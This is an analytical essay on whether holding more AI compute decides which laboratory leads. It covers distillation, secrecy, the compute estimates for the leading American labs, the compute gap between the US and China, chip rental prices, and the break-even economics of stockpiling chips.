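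Copying a new algorithm is often quick. In 2021, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team's version used about half the training compute and scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers built their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

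But the leaders can copy too, especially from laboratories that publish their models. A laboratory that copies also needs time to work out which methods matter, and then perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Ho therefore doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap.

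He finds the third method, distillation, the most promising. The term originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Developers now also use it for training on text from a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which would be about 100 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

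That work's results show how well distillation works and where it fails. The table gives scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

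The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics but scored almost a third lower than R1 in science. A lab that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model, which automated research probably needs.

Ho has only rough evidence of how much distillation helps with broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other changes also helped. People preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only 56% of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some tests. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. He also thinks a poorer laboratory would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well on many kinds of task.

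He concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though he doesn't rule it out, especially if somebody makes a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. He calls his evidence limited. The measured lag of Chinese and open models, discussed in the next section, is a partial check on his view.

Distillation would help even less in a contest between automated workforces, because Small would still need chips to run copies of the model as researchers. A smaller distilled model would need fewer chips per copy, but Large can distil its own models too, as OpenAI does with its mini versions.

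### What if the leader's methods stay secret?

Poorer laboratories can distil only from models they can use. If Large kept its best model for its own research and sold an older one, Small could learn only from the older one. Large would then have less revenue to spend on chips and less data from users. Keeping a model back is therefore most attractive when using it for research is worth more than selling it.

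Methods are already becoming harder to copy. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people might know how the newest methods work, and rivals would have fewer people to hire.

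Secrecy matters more if AI also speeds up research. Suppose Large has ten times as many chips as Small, and Large's discoveries reach Small after a fixed delay. The table combines Large's advantages in chips and algorithms.

| Growth in Large's algorithmic efficiency | Total advantage after a 3-month delay | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 13 times | 17 times | 30 times |
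| 10 times a year | 18 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 100 times a year | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With a six-month delay, speeding up progress from tenfold to a hundredfold a year widens Large's total advantage from 32-fold to 100-fold, with no extra chips. Ho expects the leaders' advantage to widen in this way over the next few years, as they run more of the best AI systems on their own research. In April 2026, he thought the effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

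The delay might shrink as well, since Small could use its own automated researchers to work out what Large had done. If they cut it from six months to three, Large's advantage would stay at 32-fold even at the faster pace. Small would struggle to cut the delay much further if it had to train a new model for three months each time. But it could get most of the benefit of Large's research at once by stealing a copy of Large's model. Large's remaining advantage would then be its chips.

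Small could keep its algorithms secret too. To cancel out Large's tenfold advantage in chips, Small would need algorithms ten times as efficient as Large's, which is a year's lead if efficiency grows tenfold a year. It would also have to keep that lead even though Large can run ten times as many experiments.

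## Does having the most compute decide which laboratory leads today?

The five largest American developers differ much less in compute than Small and Large do. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the developer with the most compute had about three times as much as the one with the least. The table gives the figures in H100-equivalents, with Epoch's rougher estimates for a year earlier.

| Laboratory | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for December 2025 |
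|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch checked its estimate of OpenAI's compute, which is based on the electrical power the company disclosed, against a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. At the price of chip time, that bill would pay for 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

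Anthropic has not disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, so Epoch started from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI reported in a memo to its investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, and Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that about half the power feeds Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Anthropic's other chips. One check on the estimate is the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

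For Google and Meta, Epoch estimates how many chips the parent company owned, subtracts those not yet installed, and guesses the laboratory's share. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. If 69% were running and DeepMind had 46% of those, DeepMind had 1.58 million. DeepMind's share could be from a third to two-thirds, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because SpaceX has stated how many chips its data centres contain, though Epoch's documentation puts the total slightly higher, at 635,000.

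All five fleets have probably grown a great deal since. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of the year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's total will be about $29 billion, or nearly 60% of OpenAI's, up from 42% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will be about equal by the end of 2026, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each.

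### Who is ahead?

In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI.

First place on the index changes often. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Leads can also be small. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. That one-point gap is well within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's interval for one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ran from about 152 to 158.

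Surge AI's *DAYJOB* compares models from all five laboratories, but only on tax work. A model passes an attempt if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Anthropic's best model passed 10.8% of attempts, Meta's 6%, SpaceXAI's 5%, OpenAI's 4.8% and Google's 3.2%. OpenAI and Google, which have the most compute in the table, came last. Differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance, and skill at tax work is weak evidence of skill at AI research.

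Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call and places Google, Meta and xAI behind them. It cites an informal survey of programmers in which fewer than 1% preferred Google's Gemini for coding.

Anthropic shares the lead with OpenAI, although it had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. DeepMind trails both, even though it probably had nearly as much compute as OpenAI, or more.

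### How did Anthropic compete with fewer chips?

Anthropic chose to buy less compute. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Investors seemed to approve for a time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

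Part of the explanation is how Anthropic used its chips. OpenAI gave about half of its compute to research and development in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development. If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportion, it used about 720,000 H100-equivalents for that work. OpenAI would then have had 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, compared with 1.5 times as much compute in total.

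Anthropic has since moved further in that direction. It disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers.

Anthropic says in the filing that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute, and the shortage affected customers. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages and at least three occasions when attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worse. Kim concludes that underestimating demand was likely to hurt Anthropic.

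By then, though, Anthropic's success was bringing in the money for more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of compute deals in the filing, the longest running to 2036. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the leading laboratories' growth.

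A laboratory with less compute than its main rival therefore reached the frontier, but it then bought compute as fast as it could. Its compute had already grown almost sixfold in 2025, faster than that of any other laboratory in the table. Nobody knows whether it could have kept up without buying so much.

### Why did SpaceX rent its chips to a competitor?

At the end of 2024, xAI and Anthropic had almost the same amount of compute. xAI had been founded only in 2023, and by September 2024 its first 100,000 chips were running at Colossus 1, its data centre near Memphis. By October 2025 it had started up a second site, Colossus 2.

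In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal has since grown. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, it is worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which is expected in December 2026. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October.

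According to Second Thoughts, xAI had become so unimportant in AI, with key staff leaving, that it couldn't make use of Colossus 1. SpaceX may also have found the rent attractive. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price. Even after the May deal, SpaceXAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, nearly as many as Anthropic had six months earlier, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why SpaceXAI was behind.

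SpaceX's rental of chips to a leading competitor is weak evidence that it doesn't expect chips to decide the race soon. A commitment of several years would be stronger evidence, but from early 2027 either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI developed automated researchers worth more than the rent, SpaceX could take its chips back within months.

The same record gives some support to the idea that compute decides which laboratory leads. SpaceXAI's fleet only tripled in 2025, it finished the year with the least compute of the five laboratories, and its models were behind. But compute is probably not the whole explanation, because SpaceXAI and Anthropic were level in 2024, and Anthropic's success helped to pay for the extra compute it later had.

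### What did Meta get for its money?

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. About half of the chips it had running probably went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Those systems are also large AI models, and Meta credits them with much of its revenue growth, but that compute did little for its standing in frontier AI.

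In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, in one of the largest known training runs at the time. For the next generation, Llama 4, it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It trained the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, on 32,000 of them but never released it.

In 2025, Meta tried to fix the problem by hiring. Besides the pay offers described earlier, it spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Zuckerberg promised the new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The following May, Second Thoughts wrote that dysfunction and leadership changes had kept Meta from ever producing a leading general-purpose model, and that there was no obvious reason to think it would produce one.

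Meta's newer models look better. On the tax test, its Muse Wonder 1.0 scored above the OpenAI and Google models and below only three of Anthropic's. This suggests that May 2026 was too early to judge what the recruits and chips would produce, since recruits have to settle on a method, run experiments and train a model before outsiders see anything. One narrow test can't show that Meta has caught up, though.

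### Why do Google's researchers run short of chips?

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet some of its researchers left because they couldn't get enough of it. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini for companies. Search, advertising and other products use part of the rest. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*.

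Andrew Dai left Google's AI laboratory to found a start-up because he concluded that he wouldn't get the compute there to work on how models understand images. He had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, and it couldn't tell. He said that Google had paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024, and that some people gave up their work as a result.

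Ioannis Antonoglou thought Google was using too little compute for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial, general stage. He believed reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, and left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI, which now rents chips from SpaceX. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute to stay, but she declined. Her company, which has raised $335 million, has since obtained about as much compute as Google offered.

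These are mostly people who left and now run their own companies, so they may not be typical. Google says it has a rigorous process for assigning compute to its most important priorities, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said DeepMind gets what it needs to build leading models. Concentrating chips on Gemini may be the right decision, but it leaves fewer for the small, speculative projects that might produce a better algorithm.

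Automated researchers at Google would also have to compete with its cloud customers for chips. Google Cloud has over $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, which will take up some chips that DeepMind could otherwise use. A company can therefore do less research than its total stock of chips suggests, especially when its other businesses are doing well.

### Is organisation the better explanation?

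Second Thoughts explains the success of OpenAI and Anthropic by a process much older than automated AI research. A good founding team, a well-placed product and luck bring early success, which attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who bring more success. In its account, OpenAI lost ground in 2025 when it spread its efforts across video, devices and a social network, while Google was hindered by its many established products.

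This explanation fits the cases above better than the number of chips does, but it is also easier to fit after the fact, because nobody measures organisation separately from results. Successful companies look well run, and critics can always find dysfunction at one that is behind. A fair test would need someone to rate the laboratories' management first, then see who leads a year or two later.

If AI systems did most of the research, some of these advantages would shrink. A laboratory that lost its key staff could run more copies of its model. But a person or an AI system would still have to decide how many chips go to customers and which projects get the rest. People at Google disagree about both decisions.

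### How can China be sixteen times behind in chips and only months behind in models?

The compute gap between the United States and China is a better test of whether compute matters, because it is much larger than the gaps between American laboratories. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on the risks of AI, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. Yet across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so this lag is also a rough measure of how far open models are behind.

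Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2.

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that a gap of this size should by itself put China about 13 months behind. Even that seems short for a sixteenfold disadvantage. The reason is that compute and algorithms at the frontier improve so quickly that a large gap in chips is worth only a limited amount of time:

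lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(growth in one year)

Effective training compute grows through both more chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 13-fold. At that rate, a sixteenfold gap in effective compute equals 13 months of growth, and a fourfold gap equals six and a half.

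Distillation from American models may be one reason China's disadvantage looks more like fourfold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which would be like having four times as many chips. That would fit Ho's view that distillation helps poorer laboratories most but doesn't let them catch up fully.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American export rules allow. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Renting makes the sixteenfold figure uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States would need something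 like identity checks on customers to know how firms get around its rules.

Comparing the two countries' total compute may also exaggerate the gap in research compute between their laboratories. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month, and serving them takes chips. But Chinese developers have less money to spend on closing the gap. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

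The estimate of six and a half months may be too short if developers train their models with well-known tests in mind. On Surge AI's tax test, the Chinese models Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.6% and 1.2% of attempts, compared with 10.8% for Anthropic's best model. However, these two may not be the best models their developers can make, and the test is equally narrow for Chinese and American models.

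### Would a compute advantage show up yet?

By the same formula, we should expect differences in compute among the American laboratories to have little visible effect on which one leads. The table assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year and that two developers differ only in compute.

| Compute advantage | Example | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | OpenAI over Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.9 months |
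| 2.8 times | OpenAI over SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 4.8 months |
| 10 times | Large over Small | 11 months |
| 16 times | United States over China | 13 months |

A laboratory can gain or lose two months just by choosing when to release a model. Someone who thinks compute will decide the race can therefore reply that Anthropic's success is not evidence against that view, because twofold or threefold differences in compute are too small to test a claim about tenfold ones. The one large gap on record is between the United States and China, and the United States, which has more chips, is ahead.

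Smaller differences still matter, however. If DeepMind had as much compute as OpenAI but were three months behind, then by the formula, whatever was holding it back would slow it about as much as having half the chips. Management, talent and focus can therefore easily outweigh the differences in compute between today's leading laboratories, though a tenfold advantage in chips would outweigh a handicap of that size.

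It is also hard to tell how much compute improves models and how much good models help laboratories acquire compute. Laboratories with good models earn and raise more money, which they use to buy more chips. Even if compute contributed nothing to model quality, the most successful developers would end up with the most of it. Google and Meta complicate the comparison because search and advertising pay for their chips whether or not their models lead. Statistical methods are unlikely to separate these effects, because there are only five companies, and they hire one another's staff and use many of the same suppliers.

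The larger problem with using the present record as evidence is that people still direct the research at every laboratory. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do half the tasks, a laboratory with ten times the chips and the same staff has only 27% more research capacity. Having one and a half times the chips would add even less. The present record would therefore look much the same whether or not chips become decisive once AI can do nearly all the work.

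## Is it better to secure chips early or to buy them when they are needed?

A laboratory that expects chips to decide who leads once AI does nearly all the research must still choose when to buy them. Chips bought now may be several years old by then, and the same money will buy more computing later. But few chips may be for sale when every laboratory wants them. As with any other investment, a laboratory can roughly estimate the costs and returns of a stockpile.

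### What a buyer gains by waiting

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, $1 billion will buy 2.2 times as much computing in two years as it does now. Growth has been slower over the longer term. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or roughly 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

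Performance per dollar improves mostly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on H100s, then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but by then a dollar spent on Blackwell's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The worst time to stockpile is therefore just before a new generation arrives. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to Epoch AI.

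### How fast a fixed share shrinks

In a race, a laboratory's share of the world's chips matters more than the number it has. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A laboratory that held 10% of the stock and bought nothing more would have 3.3% after a year of such growth, and 1.1% after two.

Growth may have slowed since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the holding falls to 3.8% and then 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but that figure covers only the chips sold each quarter, not the installed stock. The stock would eventually grow at the same rate if sales kept to that trend.

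The date of a purchase matters a lot because later production dilutes a developer's share of the total stock. Suppose the stock triples each year and chips never wear out. A developer that bought 10% of all chips until two years ago and then stopped has 1.1% of today's stock. One that bought 10% of all chips sold in the last two years, and none before, has 8.9%. A stockpile that will matter in three years therefore consists mostly of chips that nobody has made yet, and a developer can secure those only by contract.

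The largest rivals are growing even faster. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, so a lab that matched OpenAI and then stopped buying would have about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI a year later.

### How long do chips stay useful?

Companies commonly assume that a GPU has a useful life of six years and loses the same amount of value each year. On that assumption, an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 is worth $15,000 three years later. If performance per dollar instead rose 49% a year and the chip's value fell in proportion, it would be worth about $9,000.

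Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though it calls the exact lifetimes "a matter of controversy", and investors worry that each new generation will quickly make older chips worthless. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Chips can still run finished models after that.

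Owners have little reason to switch off an old chip to save electricity. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs about 10 cents an hour, a small fraction of the chip's rental price. But leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if a site has run out of power, the owner may do better to replace working chips with new ones that get more computing from the same supply.

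Rental prices in 2026 supported the view that AI chips stay useful for many years. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every GPU it tracked rented for 9 to 143% more than six-year depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. A Korean report by 고, *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, quotes the head of the data-centre company Crusoe as saying that A100s and H100s now rent for more than when they were new. Both firms have a financial stake in AI, though, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in it and Crusoe rents out chips.

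High rents during a shortage also don't prove that chips will keep their value once supply catches up. This uncertainty matters less for a stockpile than for an ordinary cloud business, because old chips will still be valuable if automated researchers arrive and everyone wants compute. But if demand is lower than expected, the chips will lose most of their value at the same time as the laboratory has the most trouble paying its debts.

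### Why rents rose in 2026

Anyone who waited during 2025 got a lower price. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) describes advertised H100 rents falling from $8 an hour to around $3 as more than 300 providers entered the market. An index of H100 rents fell much less, and other measures rose in 2026. The table gives prices per H100-hour, which are comparable only within a row because each row covers a different kind of contract or sample.

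| Measure | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data rental index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | −23% |
| One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Prepaid reservations at Amazon | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |

The one-year prices come from The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, and Amazon's come from IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to buy GPUs in spring 2026, caused partly by demand for Anthropic's models and partly by newly funded laboratories. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21% in October.

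Advertised rental prices can be well above what customers pay for the same chip in the same week. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 while providers advertised a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices have risen more for newer chips. Andreessen Horowitz reported increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, compared with 35% for the H100.

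Demand may keep growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year at current prices, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year, and prices would have to rise until some customers gave up or moved to smaller models. Epoch calls the estimates highly uncertain. It put demand in May 2026 between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and the size of the models that produce them isn't publicly known.

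The price of compute could then rise towards the value of the work AI does with it. In the earlier worked example, one H100-equivalent did 1.8 hours of expert research every hour. If that research were worth $100 an hour, a laboratory could pay up to $180 an hour for a chip that rents for $2.74 today. The true limit is probably far lower, because automated researchers also need chips for experiments, and the millionth researcher adds less than the first. Even at a tenth of that value, renting would still be worthwhile at more than six times today's price.

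### The break-even condition

Consider a developer that can buy a data centre now or buy the same amount of computing capacity in a year. The developer will need the capacity only after that year, but can rent it out until then. Buying early is better if

R − C + q(V − P₁) > rP₀ + (P₀ − P₁)

P₀ is the cost now, P₁ is the cost in a year, and r is the interest rate. R is the rent earned during that year, and C is the cost of running the site. The chance that a buyer can't get the capacity in a year is q, and V is what that capacity would then be worth to the developer. The left side is the total benefit of buying early, and the right side is the interest plus the fall in price that the early buyer misses.

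A one-gigawatt site has a capital cost of about $32 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt campus for Anthropic. If costs fall as fast as chips have improved since 2023, the same computing capacity will cost $21.5 billion a year from now. The Dwarkesh Podcast puts the annual rent for a gigawatt at $10 to 13 billion, and this example uses $11.5 billion. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $0.6 billion a year, and staff and repairs might bring the annual running costs to $1 billion. The example assumes an interest rate of 8.5%, the highest rate on the debt that pays for Anthropic's newest chips.

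Buying early then costs $13.2 billion, of which $2.7 billion is interest and $10.5 billion is missed price falls. Rent brings in $10.5 billion after running costs, so buying early loses $2.7 billion. Without any risk of a shortage, the developer should wait. Rent would have to be $14.2 billion to cover the loss.

A small chance of a shortage is enough to make buying early better than waiting. If the capacity would be worth three times its price, a developer that can't get it loses $43 billion, so a 6% chance of being unable to get it later justifies buying early. The table gives the break-even chance for other cases.

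| Rent for the year | Capacity worth twice its price | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chips idle) | 62% | 31% | 15% |
| $7.7 billion | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| $11.5 billion | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| $15 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The case for stockpiling therefore depends heavily on chip rents in 2026. A 30% rise in rents from the middle of the podcast's range makes buying early profitable whether or not a shortage follows. If the chips sit idle, buying early is worthwhile only if the developer is fairly sure of a shortage or expects enormous gains from having the capacity.

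A developer that expects to need the capacity in five years should apply the test to each year separately. Even if buying one year ahead makes sense, buying five years ahead may lose money. The developer would miss four more years of price declines, and a shortage in the second year would not harm it because it would not yet need the chips.

The answer also depends on when new chips arrive. If performance per dollar improves only 6% in the year, as it did before Blackwell, the early buyer misses a price fall of $1.8 billion and comes out well ahead. If it doubles, the buyer misses a fall of $16 billion. Anthropic's newest sites require about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, which would raise the break-even rent to $19.6 billion. Their chips do more work per watt, so they should earn more rent, but how much more is uncertain. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of buying early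 because older chips use more electricity for the same work and will wear out sooner.

The most uncertain number is q. It is probably small in an ordinary year, but it would be much larger in the year when AI systems began to replace researchers. A developer that thinks that year is close should expect a shortage and also value the capacity highly, so people with different forecasts of AI progress can disagree strongly about whether to secure the same chips early.

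### Why money may not buy compute when it matters

The supply of chips can't rise quickly when demand jumps. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each AI chip, was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, and three companies make nearly all of it. The cloud provider Nebius expects to sell all its 2027 capacity and thinks 2028 may be similar.

A laboratory could in principle outbid the people who already have chips. But in the shortage of spring 2026, customers kept their rented GPUs even as prices rose. They would have more reason to keep them if the chips ran automated researchers, since a rival would have to offer more than that research was worth to them. The winning bidder might then pay the previous holder nearly all that the compute was worth.

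Suppliers also choose their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of a less powerful card that Nvidia may legally sell them, but it could reportedly make only 3 million in 2027. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, nearly five times as much. These buyers had money, but export controls and Nvidia's policies kept most of them from getting the chips they wanted. The price of the rack also suggests that the last column of the table is not unrealistic.

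China is the clearest example of a physical stockpile. According to Epoch AI, about 38% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 had no known use in AI chips. This fits reports that Chinese companies were storing it before American export controls took effect. Storing hardware makes sense in such a case because the buyers knew roughly when their supply would stop.

Growing faster than the rest of the market will also become harder. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still expand by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, neither could grow much faster than total production except by taking chips from the other.

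### Owning, leasing and other ways to prepare

A developer doesn't have to buy chips to prepare for a shortage.

| Method | What the developer has in a shortage | What happens if automation comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Capacity that no landlord can withdraw | The developer bears the whole fall in value |
| Long lease | Capacity until the lease ends | Payments continue even if the chips are little use |
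| Option on capacity | The right to rent at agreed terms | The developer loses only the fee |
| Shares in chipmakers or power companies | Money | The shares may rise or fall for other reasons |

Leases differ mainly in who can end them early. Either company can end SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so it offers little protection against a shortage. In October 2026, Amazon charged $5.97 per H100-hour for prepaid reservations and $6.88 on demand, so customers paid less if they gave up the option to stop at any time.

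An option would suit a developer that considers early automation possible but unlikely, because it costs little if nothing happens. Anthropic has something similar at its Lake Mariner data-centre project in New York, where the cloud company Fluidstack leases the buildings on Anthropic's behalf for ten years and can extend the lease twice, by five years each time. This right covers only the buildings and their power, so Anthropic would still need chips. The seller of an option on working chips would have to keep them available, and would probably charge a great deal for that in a shortage.

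Nvidia shares protect a developer's budget better than its research. If a shortage raised Nvidia's profits, a laboratory with shares would have more money, but it might still find nobody willing to sell it compute. Shares can also fall while rents rise. When Andreessen Horowitz published its figures on rising rents, Nvidia's shares had fallen 7.6% that month because investors doubted that spending on data centres would be profitable. Polymarket, a prediction market, offers bets on the rental price itself, according to Kavout's *Why Are Nvidia H100 GPU Rental Prices Surging*, but these also pay out only money, not compute.

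The costs of Anthropic's newest sites suggest a mixed approach. The data centres required about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt, while the chips for roughly a gigawatt required $34.5 billion. Sites and power connections take the longest to obtain, and they lose value slowly, so a developer could secure them years ahead for about a quarter of the total cost, then order chips about a year before it needs them. If the chips didn't arrive, the developer would be left with an empty building.

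### How laboratories weigh the danger of buying too much

Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against over-buying, and that the bills could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Buying too little sends customers to competitors, as Anthropic found during its own shortage.

Laboratories must order compute before they know their future revenue. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says that small changes in monthly growth lead to "very, very different outcomes" within a year or two, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A company that grows 12% a month is about 15 times as large after two years, compared with about 10 times at 10% a month. If Anthropic planned for 12% and got 10%, about a third of its compute would have no customers.

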